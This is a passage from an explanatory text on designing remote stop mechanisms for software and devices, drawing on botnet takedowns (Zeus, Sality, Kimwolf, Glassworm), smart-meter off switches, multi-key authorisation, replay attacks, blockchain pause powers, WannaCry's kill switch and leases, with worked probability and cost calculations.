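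Isolating the bots therefore fails while a backup channel survives, because isolation triggers the backup. When a sinkhole cuts off updates, the bots wait seven days and then try to reach their controller through another channel. Defenders can sometimes prevent this by sending the responses the bots check for. Bots in the Kelihos botnet didn't turn to their backup as long as the sinkholes kept answering. With Zeus, answering wasn't enough because the bots required a signed update, which the defenders couldn't produce. Rossow and colleagues concluded that sinkholing Zeus would work only temporarily unless the defenders also closed the backup channels.

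A lawful program can have the same fault. If its copies look for a backup server when the main one stops responding, switching off the main server won't stop them. The operator has to put the stop order on every server that the copies might contact.

### GameOver Zeus and Sality

In 2014, police and security companies took down the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, usually called GameOver Zeus, by closing all its channels at once. According to CrowdStrike, which took part, the defenders reconstructed the formula that generated the botnet's domain names and made two long lists of the names it would produce, one for .ru names and one for the rest. They redirected those names to their own machines. They also used the peer-to-peer network to spread a list of contacts that kept the controller from adding new ones and gradually locked the bots into the defenders' sinkhole.

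They also had to disrupt the controller's servers at the same time. Otherwise he could have used the first few hours, when the sinkhole had reached only some of the bots, to take the rest back. The peer-to-peer attack alone would probably have ended as the 2013 paper predicted.

Sality lasted much longer. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike sinkholed both of its remaining networks, working with the FBI, other agencies and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the team replaced the genuine addresses on the bots' lists with those of sinkholes, starting with the publicly reachable machines that held the network together. Machines behind firewalls had been the obstacle in 2013. This time the defenders waited for them to contact a sinkhole during their 40-minute checks, then cleared their lists.

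Sality had no backup channel of its own, but its bots downloaded other malware from ordinary websites, and that malware could have restored the controller's access. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized the domains in the United States while police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against those in Europe.

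The operation overturned the paper's conclusion about Sality, but only after thirteen years. In *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, Martin (2026) reports that Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the paper and now works at CrowdStrike, called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover. The botnet had also become much smaller, which probably made it easier to capture. CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000 infected machines, whereas the 2012 sensors recorded about a million addresses a day, though the two counts measure different things.

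Sality's age also helped the defenders. Sality spreads by attaching itself to other programs' files, and CrowdStrike argues that its author could never update it properly because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Every weakness in how its bots communicated was therefore permanent. Few operators of lawful software would accept that, but sellers of devices that can't be updated are in the same position.

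The claim that the controller has lost the whole network comes from CrowdStrike, which did the work and made the claim within days of the event. Even if the claim is right, Sality hasn't stopped. It and whatever it installed are still on the machines, and CrowdStrike warns that the installed malware remains active. Nothing in the operation would obviously keep an infected file from infecting another computer through a shared drive. Sinkholing doesn't itself raise *k*, the rate of removal in the earlier formula. That rate depends on whether thousands of owners act on a letter from their internet provider.

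### Removing the program as well

Police sometimes get control of the channel that carries a botnet's orders and can use it to remove the malware. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware. German police then sent the infected machines an update that deleted Emotet on 25 April. By November, another botnet, TrickBot, had begun installing new copies of Emotet on machines it had already infected.

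The earlier formula applies only when new copies come from existing ones, and Emotet's came from outside. A program can return even after every copy is removed if somebody still has the code and a way to distribute it. In a company, the equivalent is a colleague with an old installation file.

The FBI did something similar to Qakbot in 2023, on a larger scale. The malware had infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reported that the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to instruct the infected computers to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. The operation did not remove other malware, so a computer that Qakbot had already opened to another gang could remain infected.

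The people behind Qakbot didn't give up either. When prosecutors later charged its alleged leader, an FBI official said in a U.S. Department of Justice statement that the takedown had crippled the botnet, but that the man had "brazenly continued" to supply criminals with his malware by other methods. The uninstaller worked on the copies, but he was still free and could make new ones.

### Control addresses on a blockchain

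Seizing a domain name works because the registrar, the company that keeps the record, obeys court orders. Some botnet operators have moved the record somewhere no company can change it.

The operators of Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, responded to repeated takedowns by changing how the bots found their control server. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company Qianxin, gives the timeline for December 2025. On December 1, XLab took over one of the domains where the bots looked for the server. Others took down a second domain on December 4, and a new version of the malware with six new domains appeared two days later. After another takedown on December 10, the operators released a replacement the next day. On December 12, they began publishing the server's address in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on the Ethereum blockchain.

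XLab estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. On 4 December, about 1.83 million IP addresses connected to a domain XLab controlled, partly because bots that had lost their usual server were trying to reach another. XLab could count the bots but couldn't tell them to stop, because they check a digital signature before accepting instructions. After the operators replaced their server addresses, the daily count fell to about 200,000.

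Thousands of computers hold copies of the blockchain's record, and only someone with the right key can change it. There is "no company to serve with a law enforcement order" (CyberScoop, *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*). If the police seize the control server, the operator can rent another and publish its address in the record, where the bots will find it.

XLab's claim that the channel can't be blocked seems too strong. The blockchain record contains only the address of a server, which is an ordinary machine that its hosting company could shut down. *Kimwolf v7*, by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced servers used by the latest version to a single network in Saint Petersburg. The bots read the Ethereum blockchain through public services, and such traffic from a television is fairly conspicuous. Unit 42 advises companies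 to watch for this traffic rather than block the services, since they have legitimate users. Police who obtained the key to the record could presumably redirect the bots to a sinkhole. But these measures depend on foreign hosting companies, attentive network owners or an arrest, all of which are slower than a court order to a registrar. Kimwolf also has a backup on Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

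The largest operation against Kimwolf so far took place on 19 March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the seizure of domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure belonging to Kimwolf, the related botnet Aisuru and two others. Together, the four botnets had infected over three million devices. Canadian and German police acted against the alleged operators the same day. But Unit 42 had already found the new version of Kimwolf, with its blockchain lookup and Tor backup, on 3 February. The French technology site Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV* (2026) concludes that the operators were already abandoning the architecture the authorities targeted.

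According to CyberScoop, it is unclear whether the people who ran the earlier versions also made this one or someone else borrowed the name. Police arrested a Canadian man in May on suspicion of running the botnet.

It is hard to tell how much the seizure achieved. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports figures from StormWall, a company that sells protection against denial-of-service attacks. StormWall counted 26% fewer attacks in Russia in April than in March, but 94% more in May than in March. The company has an interest in alarming figures, and its count covers only Russia and includes attacks from every source. The figures are consistent with a brief disruption followed by a recovery, but other botnets could have caused the same rise.

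Defenders report a better result against Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers. Its operators published its control addresses on the Solana blockchain and also used a file-sharing network, Google Calendar entries and ordinary servers. CrowdStrike reports in *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) that it, Google and Shadowserver cut all four channels at the same moment on 26 May 2026, because any one left working would have let the operators rebuild the others. CrowdStrike says the infected machines now contact an address it controls and can't receive new instructions.

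CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it closed the blockchain channel. Nobody can delete the old entries, so the defenders may have seized the servers those entries pointed to, or used the other channels to redirect the bots. Whether the result lasts may depend on whether the operators can still publish a new entry that infected machines will read. Other criminals are copying the method. Clubic mentions Dysphoria, a botnet of 200,000 devices that uses the same mechanism to survive takedowns.

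## Deciding who may give the stop order

XLab couldn't stop Kimwolf without the botnet's signing key, but anyone with the key could have stopped the whole botnet with one message. An operator who signs stop orders deliberately creates such a key, and has to decide who may use it and what happens if someone steals it.

### Mozi and Parity

In August 2023, somebody shut down Mozi, a botnet made up mostly of home routers and video recorders. The number of active bots collapsed in India and, about a week later, in China. The security company ESET traced this to a control message that told the bots to download an update, which stopped the original malware and replaced it. The bots accepted the message because it was correctly signed with the botnet's own key. ESET thought that either Mozi's creators had shut it down or the Chinese authorities had forced them to, but the signature can't show which.

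Parity, a company that made software for the Ethereum blockchain, lost a program in 2017 because nobody had claimed the power to delete it. Its customers kept money in shared wallets that released a payment only if several owners approved. All the wallets relied on one common library, a program stored on the blockchain. The approval rule did not cover the library itself, which a single owner could delete. The library had a setup function that made whoever called it the owner, and Parity had never called it. In November 2017 a user called it and then deleted the library. He said it was an accident. Almost 600 wallets stopped working, with more than 500,000 ether inside, worth roughly $150 million at the time.

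Mozi's stop command was well protected, but the key holder was unknown. Parity had left its stop command open to anyone. Most operators will avoid Parity's mistake once they know about it, but it is much harder to decide who should hold a key that can stop something millions of people depend on.

### The off switch in a smart meter

Energy companies want a remote off switch mainly to deal with unpaid bills. Moving a customer to prepayment used to take a court order and a home visit, but with a smart meter it takes one message. Anderson and Fuloria describe how an attacker could abuse the switch. He takes over the head-end, the central computer that sends orders to the meters, and orders them all to cut the supply. He then changes the meters' cryptographic keys to a value that only he knows, or that nobody knows. The company can't switch the meters back on, because they now reject its orders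 as forgeries.

The change of keys prevents the company from restoring power as soon as it regains the head-end. Electricians have to bridge the dead meters by hand, and some householders do the same and may electrocute themselves. In *Smart meter security*, a later survey, Anderson and Fuloria guessed that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house and replace the meters or give them new keys. They estimated that replacing 100 million European meters would cost perhaps $20 billion.

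One remedy is a button on every meter that turns the power back on regardless of what the head-end commands, but a customer cut off for not paying could press it too. People already steal electricity in more elaborate ways. For example, criminals have stolen machines that issue prepayment codes and used them to sell energy at a discount.

A button that releases a limited reserve of electricity avoids most of these problems. Many prepayment meters have a reserve of about 20 kWh, which a customer can release by pressing a red button when her credit runs out. That would power a typical British home for two or three days. A customer in debt can take only the reserve, and everyone has power for some time during an attack. This works only if no remote order can disable the button, which is hard to ensure in a meter that accepts new software over the network.

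Anderson and Fuloria point out that an order raising the tariff to an absurd level would also cut off prepayment customers, because it would soon use up their credit. For shortages, they propose that the company raise the price from 15p to 150p per kWh for two hours instead of cutting households off. People with batteries would switch to them, and everyone else would stay connected. This removes one of the reasons for having an off switch, but an attacker could send the price order as well, so the meter should have a maximum price that no remote order can change.

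### Shared control and backup keys

Anderson and Fuloria looked for a way to recover in the design of nuclear weapons, which lets authority pass to other people so that an attack on the president doesn't leave the arsenal useless. Suppose every meter contained the verification keys of all six large energy suppliers that Britain had at the time. If a thief stole one company's signing key and blacked out its customers, those customers could register with a competitor, which would take over their meters with a signed order and restore the supply. The risk of losing customers would give each company a good reason to guard its key.

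But a thief who stole any one of the six keys could use the mechanism meant for recovering from an attack to take over every meter in the country. Anderson and Fuloria therefore suggest that a takeover should need two companies, or one company and the regulator.

A backup key is another way to deal with theft. The manufacturer puts two verification keys in each meter and keeps the signing key for one of them offline. If a thief steals the everyday signing key, the manufacturer uses the backup to override it and certify a new one. Anderson and Fuloria imagine the backup in a bank vault that opens only after the regulator has applied to a court. This protects the backup well, but homes stay without power while lawyers prepare the application.

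A thief could steal the backup key too, and a backup for the backup would have the same weakness. Someone has to hold the last key, and Anderson and Fuloria wonder whether a manufacturer or a regulator will want to if it brings legal liability. A backup key also does little against a dishonest employee whose job is to send orders. Requiring a second approver or a delay is more useful in that case.

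### Notice periods, rate limits and random delays

Anderson and Fuloria would have the meter notify its user of a move to prepayment and then wait, say, 14 days before switching. If four million households received that notice on the same morning, the company would hear about it long before anyone lost power. But a company managing a sudden shortage can't wait two weeks. It needs an emergency command that skips the notice, and an attacker would choose that command.

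A rate limit caps the number of orders in a given period. In Anderson and Fuloria's version, the regulator's key sits inside equipment that normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day, so a thief who captured the equipment couldn't seize the whole country overnight. The limit slows down the rescue just as much. Suppose it is 5,000 a day and an attacker has switched off all four million customers of one company. Recovery would then take

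4,000,000 / 5,000 = 800 days

or more than two years, which may be slower than sending someone to every house. With a limit of 100,000 a day, recovery would take 40 days, but a thief could also seize 100,000 meters a day.

The company can do better by limiting the off command as well. If the attacker can switch off only 5,000 homes a day and the company catches him after two days, he has blacked out 10,000 homes, and the company's rivals can take those over in another two days. The other customers still have power, so their new keys are less urgent. The limit has to be somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because if it is a setting in the head-end, he'll change it before he starts.

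A delay inside the meter meets that condition, at least until he can replace the meter's software. In *Delay Makes a Difference*, Temple, Chen and Tippenhauer (2013) designed random delays for disconnection orders and tested them against sophisticated simulated attacks. They found that a geometric delay could greatly reduce the size of an attack with little effect on a utility's daily work.

In a geometric delay, the meter effectively rolls a die at regular intervals and disconnects when a particular number comes up. If the chance is *p* in each interval, the share of meters that have disconnected after *t* intervals is

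1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ

Suppose each meter has a 1 in 60 chance of carrying out a disconnection order each minute, so that the average wait is an hour. For a customer who hasn't paid for months, an hour makes no difference. In an attack on four million meters, about 67,000 disconnect in the first minute and 620,000 in the first ten. If the company cancels the order at that point, about 3.4 million homes never lose power. The company has to sign the cancellation with a key that the attacker doesn't have. The meters should also delay key changes, or the attacker will lock the company out while meters are still waiting to disconnect.

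A fixed delay of one hour would give the company more time, but if the company missed the deadline, all four million homes would lose power at once. That could spread the damage to people whose meters the attacker never touched, because a power grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. In *Remote control of smart meters*, Costache, Tudor and colleagues (2012) simulated an attacker who used remote shutoff to disturb the grid's frequency and possibly cause a blackout, and another who pushed the voltage out of its safe range. Random delays spread the change over time, which gives the grid a chance to adjust.

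### How Britain guards the switch

In Great Britain, energy suppliers send commands to smart meters through a network run by the Data Communications Company (DCC), which limits the rate of those commands. Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each supplier files a limit for each type of command. If it files none for a critical command, the limit is zero commands in 24 hours. Smart DCC's *SEC Appendix AM*, which covers the first generation of meters, defines a critical instruction as one that could affect a home's energy supply or the security of its devices.

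DCC quarantines any orders above the limit and alerts the supplier. To release them, the supplier has to send a signed file marking each order for release or deletion, and DCC then has up to 24 hours to act. After five days, DCC archives any orders still in quarantine, and it deletes them 30 days later. DCC also sets limits on the total from all suppliers, according to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*. Those limits would catch an attacker who spread his orders over several suppliers to stay below each one's limit.

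A thief would want to raise the limit first. That would require a different signing key, and DCC may take up to 72 hours to process a new limit, or 24 if the supplier gives a good reason for haste. If the new limit looks out of line with DCC's guidance, DCC phones a senior person at the supplier to ask whether it is right. This check doesn't depend on any key the thief may have stolen.

These rules won't catch an attacker who stays under the limit. For a supplier that normally disconnects 500 homes a day, the limit is presumably somewhat higher than 500. The rules can also delay legitimate orders. If a supplier disconnects too many homes by mistake, its orders to reconnect them may be quarantined too.

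Smart Energy Code Company's *SMKI Recovery Key Guidance* (2016, revised 2021) describes two backup keys for Britain's smart metering system, the Recovery key and the Contingency key, which DCC may use only with a committee's approval. The committee tries to meet on the day it hears of a stolen or lost key. It must consider, among other things, how many customers the backup key would help, what it would cost to replace their meters instead, and that using the key makes its later theft more likely. The committee may decide without complete information, and it rehearses such decisions at least once a year.

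The guidance requires the supplier to provide a list of the meters affected by the stolen key, which a supplier could easily overlook until it is too late. DCC can't recover the meters without that list, so an operator with backup keys also needs the register of copies recommended in the previous section, stored where an attacker can't reach it.

### How many key holders should have to agree

A rule that two companies must approve a takeover is a simple form of *k*-of-*n* authorisation, under which an order is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders approve it. Suppose a company gives keys to five people. Each is reachable in an emergency with probability 0.9, and an attacker controls each one's key with probability 0.01, all independently. A stop fails if fewer than *k* holders are reachable:

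P(failed stop) = Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1⁵⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1

Here C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of five. The attacker can cause a false stop if he controls at least *k* keys:

P(false stop) = Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99⁵⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to 5

| Approvals needed (*k*) | Failed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.00046 | 0.00098 |
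| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.00000005 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.0000000001 |

If any one of the five holders can give the stop order, it almost always gets through, but an attacker has about a 5% chance of being able to send it too. If all five have to approve, an attacker has almost no chance of sending it, but the company can't stop its program 41% of the time.

If a false stop and a failed stop are equally harmful, and the company has one real emergency in the period that the table covers, two of five is a better rule than three of five, with a total error of 0.0014 against 0.0086. Many people would choose three of five because it is a majority, but it is better only when a false stop does more than about eight times as much harm as a failed one. A false stop could easily be that harmful if the switch can black out a country. If a program is losing money every second, a failed stop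 may be the worse error, but it would have to be more than 100 times as harmful as a false stop before a single approval was best.

The table probably makes every rule look safer than it is, because key holders aren't independent. They are all likely to be asleep at three in the morning, and a network failure can cut off everyone who uses the same phone company. If there is a 1% chance that all five are unreachable at once, the risk of a failed stop with *k* = 1 rises from 0.00001 to 0.01.

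An attacker may also get several keys at once. The five people may use the same brand of device to store them, or depend on the same supplier. Anderson and Fuloria note that someone who stole a meter manufacturer's key could issue false certificates for all the energy companies, so requiring three companies to agree wouldn't help. A 1-in-1,000 chance of such a common failure raises the risk of a false stop to about 0.001 for both *k* = 3 and *k* = 5, so the two extra approvals add almost no protection. For *k* = 5, that risk is ten million times the figure in the table.

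In October 2024 attackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service that runs on several blockchains, by compromising the hardware wallets of people who held its signing keys. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that the service's council took almost two hours to pause it on all the chains, and then removed the compromised signers. An operator can lower this risk by giving the keys to people in different organisations who use different equipment, but these people will usually take longer to reach, which raises the chance of a failed stop.

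A key holder can also refuse. An attacker who wants to keep the program running has to bribe or threaten three key holders under a three-of-five rule, but only one under a five-of-five rule.

### Keys that secure the internet's routes and names

A cryptographic key may give its holder the power to stop a service, even if nobody designed the key for that. In *Internet Kill Switches Demystified*, Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues (2017) studied two systems that protect the internet from forged information. DNSSEC adds signatures to the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. BGPsec adds signatures to the messages that networks exchange about which addresses they can reach.

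Both systems are hierarchical. In DNSSEC, the root key authenticates the key of .com, which authenticates the key of example.com. A computer that checks the signatures rejects the answer if any of these checks fails. Someone who steals the signing key of .com can therefore publish a false record for the key of example.com, and every computer that checks strictly will treat that site as a fake. In the routing system, a registry that has certified a network can revoke the certificate. Networks that check certificates then reject its routes and can no longer reach its addresses.

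Recovery is slow because computers keep copies of old records to save time. Some records at the root stay valid for 48 hours. Rothenberger and colleagues estimate that recovery would take more than 48 hours after the theft of the root naming key, more than 24 hours for a key such as .com's, and up to 48 hours for the main routing keys. An attack on the naming and routing systems at once could last longer, since engineers need each system to repair the other.

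The estimates assume that everybody uses both systems and can't fall back on the older, unsigned versions. That was far from true in 2017, when computers checked about 13% of name lookups and only about 6% of advertised address blocks had signed records. The older versions also have weaknesses, and Rothenberger and colleagues argue that an attacker with such resources could use those instead. They add that signatures don't remove the danger, because the authority that can vouch for a network or a name can also stop vouching for it. They recommend that designers of new systems avoid a single central authority. That would limit how much a thief could shut down with one key, but nobody could then quickly revoke a criminal's certificate everywhere.

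The naming system's root also uses a *k*-of-*n* rule. Its key sits in tamper-resistant hardware at several sites. If all of that hardware becomes inaccessible, five of the seven people who hold shares of a backup key must bring their shares together to unlock a copy of the root key. If each person had a 90% chance of being able to come, they would fall short 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.86% for a three-of-five rule. A 2.6% risk seems acceptable for a recovery that can take two days, but much less so for a stop order needed within minutes.

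### Repeated and delayed orders

Even if the right people hold the keys, an attacker can record one of their genuine orders and replay it. Anderson and Fuloria give simplified versions of the meter's messages, "off" and "on, 100 kWh", each protected by a secret key. Nothing in these versions distinguishes today's message from last month's. A customer who had bought 100 kWh once could replay the "on" message every week and never pay again, and someone who had recorded the "off" message could cut off her power whenever he liked. A replayed "start" order is just as dangerous to an operator who has shut down a faulty program, because it carries a genuine signature and so restarts the program.

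A serial number inside the signed message prevents anyone from reusing an old order, provided the number rises with every order and each copy of the software stores the highest one it has accepted. If the last number was 41, the copy accepts 42 and rejects 41 or anything lower. British energy suppliers number the files that set their rate limits in this way to prevent replay (Smart DCC, 2023). Without the numbers, a thief could resend an old file from a week when the limit was high.

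The number has to survive a restart. If an engineer restores a copy from a backup made when the last order was 30, the copy will accept orders 31 to 41 again. The message should also name the program it is meant for, or an attacker could record a stop order for a test system and send it to the real one.

Numbering the orders doesn't protect against an attacker who delays one. Suppose an operator sends order 42 to stop a machine, the attacker intercepts it, and the operator has someone stop the machine by hand. A week later, when the machine is running again, the attacker lets order 42 through. The machine hasn't received that order before, so it stops. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) describes such an attack on the channel through which German companies control equipment in customers' homes. The researchers developed the attack in theory and then carried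 it out in a laboratory, but whether it succeeds depends on how a manufacturer has implemented the protocols. Their estimate of the effect on the German grid is a projection that leaves out how parts of the grid affect one another.

They recommend putting the time inside the message, so that the equipment can reject an old one, and closing idle connections sooner, which limits how long an attacker can hold an order. But a laptop that was off for three weeks will reject a stop order that expired after one hour, so the operator has to sign a new one when the laptop comes back. The equipment also needs a reliable clock, since an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired order valid again.

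### The dispute over pausing blockchain protocols

Many financial services run as blockchain programs, usually called protocols, that hold customers' money under rules that are supposed to apply without anyone's permission. A thief who finds a flaw can empty a protocol within minutes. Some developers therefore keep the power to pause their protocols, while others think nobody should have that power.

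Supporters of a pause power point to past losses. Euler Finance, a lending protocol, had no immediate override when an attacker took $197 million in March 2023, and it recovered the money only by negotiating with him. Opponents reply that merely having a pause power is dangerous, because a thief can steal the key, a government can pressure the people who hold it, and those people may freeze a rival's money for their own reasons. MakerDAO, one of the oldest protocols, had an emergency shutdown that would have returned the collateral to its users, but has since abandoned it. Elem and Talmon attribute this partly to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously.

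Elem and Talmon also tried to measure how well such powers work. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that somebody could in principle have intervened in 601 of them, which together cost about $9.6 billion. People actually used emergency powers in 130. For 52 of these, the researchers verified the timing, the outcome and who had made the decision:

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Containment success |
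|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38% |
| An appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or other community process | 5 | days to weeks | 88% |

The times are plausible, since a few key holders can act sooner than thousands of voters. The success rates are harder to interpret. Voting seems to do better, but in several of its five cases someone else had already frozen the money and the vote only decided how to return it. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Elem and Talmon count BNB Chain's 2022 halt among the key holders' cases, although its staff had to persuade the validators one by one. With nine cases in one group and five in the other, moving a single case could change the result noticeably.

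Narrow interventions, such as freezing one account or switching off one function, contained attacks about as often as pausing a whole protocol or chain did, and were slightly faster at the median. If this holds in a larger sample, developers could give up the broadest powers with little loss of protection. A pause helps less against attacks that finish within a single transaction, because the money is gone before anyone can react. To stop these attacks, some protocols now have the network simulate each transaction first and drop it if it would break a stated rule.

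To compare designs, Elem and Talmon add up the costs of each one:

expected cost = cost of concentrated power + Σ P(attack) × (time to contain × loss per hour + disruption)

The sum runs over the different kinds of attack. Suppose a protocol has a 10% chance of an attack each year, and an attacker would take $40 million an hour. The protocol would lose an average of $2 million a year if key holders could stop the attack in half an hour, and $5 million if a council took an hour and a quarter. If a pause is equally disruptive either way, the key holders are the better choice as long as the extra cost of concentrating power in their hands is less than $3 million a year.

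Nobody knows that last figure, and the two sides disagree mostly about it. Elem and Talmon estimate it from a protocol's market value and from public opinion. To measure opinion, they used software to score the tone of 271 forum and Twitter posts from −1 to +1, and the average was +0.028. They take this as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions, but an average so close to zero supports neither side. The tone of a post written after a rescue is also weak evidence of what its author would pay to use a protocol that nobody can pause.

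Developers have tried to limit the power to stop a system rather than grant it in full or leave it out. Curve, an exchange, has an emergency council that can stop the payment of rewards but can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. At Liqwid, a lending protocol, a single signature is enough to halt the markets within 5 to 15 minutes if the price data fail. Liqwid also has a separate group of guardians, at least four of whom must agree to a pause.

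Balancer, another exchange, gave its developers a pause power that expired after a fixed time, so that each pool of money would eventually be beyond anyone's control. (Under a lease, the program's permission to run expires instead.) In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in several of its pools. The team paused the newer pools, where the power hadn't yet expired, and contained the loss, but it could no longer pause the older ones, and the theft from those succeeded. Balancer's next version gives the pause power to an emergency council with a written mandate.

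## Getting the order through, and deciding what silence means

An attacker who can't forge a stop order may still be able to block it, by flooding the control channel or cutting a cable. The outcome then depends on what the program does when no messages arrive.

A program that uses stop on signal runs until it receives a stop order. Suppose a thief has taken over a company's payment service and is sending himself money. If he floods the engineers' link to the service with traffic, their stop order can't get through and the payments continue. A program that uses stop on silence stops unless permission to run keeps arriving, so the same flood would end the theft. But a rival could then take the service offline by flooding the link, without a key or access to the servers.

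### Needham's burglar alarm

Needham analysed a blocked channel in 1994, for companies that monitor alarmed vaults. A controller in the vault is connected over a network to a server at the alarm company. If the controller sent a message only when it detected a burglar, anyone who cut the wire could rob the vault undetected. Needham therefore wanted the controller and server to exchange messages continuously, with encrypted serial numbers so that nobody could impersonate either one. When the exchange stops, the company can send the police without first finding out why.

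Needham's burglar defeats this design by cutting the wire and waiting for everyone to blame a fault, so that silence seems ordinary. Stopping on silence has the same weakness. After a few needless shutdowns, engineers will be tempted to switch the check off, so an attacker who wants the program to be hard to stop later has a reason to cause those shutdowns.

Needham's answer was to hide from the network which customer each message belongs to. An attacker who can't pick out one vault's messages has to disrupt every customer's, and the alarm company is unlikely to mistake that for a fault on one line. An operator can do something similar by using the same encrypted connection for the program's ordinary work and its permission to run. An attacker can then block the permission only by cutting off the program altogether, which would put it out of action for most users anyway.

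Constant messages from every vault cost money, so an alarm company might put a small server in the telephone exchange to check on nearby vaults and report only trouble. Needham warned against doing this without thought, because the company would have to trust that server and everyone who maintains it. A dishonest employee could make it report that all was well, and an attacker who disabled it would set off the alarm for every vault it watched. An operator who lets a local server give software permission to run takes on both risks.

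### WannaCry's kill switch

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding ransoms around the world, including at hospitals across Britain. Each copy first tried to connect to a domain name that nobody had registered. It exited if the connection succeeded, and otherwise encrypted the machine's files and looked for other machines to infect.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, registered the domain that afternoon, as he routinely did with domains he found in malware. He recalls in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that a colleague initially told him the registration had triggered the encryption. He checked by running the worm twice on a test machine. It did nothing when it could reach the domain, and encrypted his files when it couldn't.

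WannaCry thus had a form of stop on signal, and any answer from the domain counted as the signal. Hutchins doubts that this was meant as a kill switch. Researchers often study malware on isolated machines that answer every request for a domain, including domains that don't exist. He thinks the worm was meant to detect such a machine and exit before anyone could examine it, and that registering the domain made every new copy exit as if it were on one.

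Attackers soon tried to block the signal. *WannaCry* (2017), by Hutchins's employer Kryptos Logic, describes repeated floods of traffic against the domain, starting with one from Mirai, a botnet of hacked household devices. The traffic peaked at 20 gigabits per second, according to International Business Times. If the domain had stopped answering, new copies of the worm would have started encrypting files again.

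Some defenders nearly achieved what the attackers wanted. TechCrunch reported that French police seized two of the researchers' servers because they thought the machines were helping to spread the worm. Kryptos Logic also suspected that some internet providers and firewall operators had blocked the domain. Blocking a domain that malware contacts is usually sensible, but WannaCry went ahead if it got no answer, so a block put the machines behind it in greater danger.

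The company kept the domain running with spare capacity and help from larger firms, and later moved it to Cloudflare, which specialises in absorbing floods of traffic. It estimated that the kill switch had averted 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in two weeks. The researchers had counted about 727,000 IP addresses, and the estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about how many machines share an address and how often people restart Windows.

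Even while the domain was online, the switch did little to stop copies that were already running, because a copy contacted the domain only when it started. A copy installed before the domain was registered would check again when the machine restarted, but by then the machine's files were probably lost. An operator who wants to stop programs that are already running has to make them check repeatedly. Anyone could also release a version of WannaCry without the check, as Hutchins pointed out at the time.

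### How a lease works

A lease is the usual way to make software stop on silence. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it for a different problem, keeping files consistent when many workstations store their own copies. The paper defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period.

In their example, a workstation fetches a typesetting program from a file server and receives a ten-second lease on it. If someone runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation can use its stored copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server first. When an administrator wants to install a new version, the server requests approval from every workstation with a lease. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that workstation's lease to run out and then installs the new version.

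Leases are useful for a kill switch because the server waits for them to expire. When a workstation goes silent, the server can't distinguish a crash from a lost connection, but it doesn't have to, because a correctly working machine won't use the old version once its lease has expired.

To be able to stop the program, the operator sets up a renewal server that grants each copy a lease, which is permission to run for, say, ten minutes. The lease is a signed message that names the copy and its time limit. Every two minutes the copy requests a new lease to replace the old one. To stop the program, the operator sets the server to refuse these requests, and each copy stops when its last lease runs out. This also stops copies that nobody listed and copies on machines that nobody can reach, which a stop order would miss. To keep a copy running, an attacker has to forge a new lease, which requires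 the signing key.

Gray and Cheriton worked out how much traffic such a system creates. If each of *N* clients reads a file *R* times a second and can use a lease for *t* seconds, the server handles

2*NR* / (1 + *Rt*)

renewal messages a second. On the system they measured, *R* was 0.864. A ten-second lease therefore cut this traffic to about a tenth of what it would have been if the workstations had asked permission for every read. The server's total load came within 5% of what it would have been with leases that never expired, so a longer lease would have saved very little. Their measurements come from 1989 and a single workstation's activity, but a short lease is still cheap for most programs. If 10,000 copies renew every two minutes, the server receives about 83 requests a second.

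They also describe a way to end a lease without sending a cancellation message. The server periodically sends all its clients one message that extends the leases on widely used files, and it leaves out any file that is about to change. An operator could similarly broadcast a signed list of the programs that may run, and stop a program by dropping it from the list.

### Choosing the length of a lease

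With a ten-minute lease that the copy renews every two minutes, a program whose permission the operator withdraws just after a renewal runs for ten more minutes. If the operator withdraws it just before the next renewal, the program runs for eight. An attacker who blocks renewals to shut down a legitimate program likewise has to keep the block up for eight to ten minutes. In general, for a lease of length *T* that a copy renews every *r* minutes, both times lie between

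*T* − *r* and *T*

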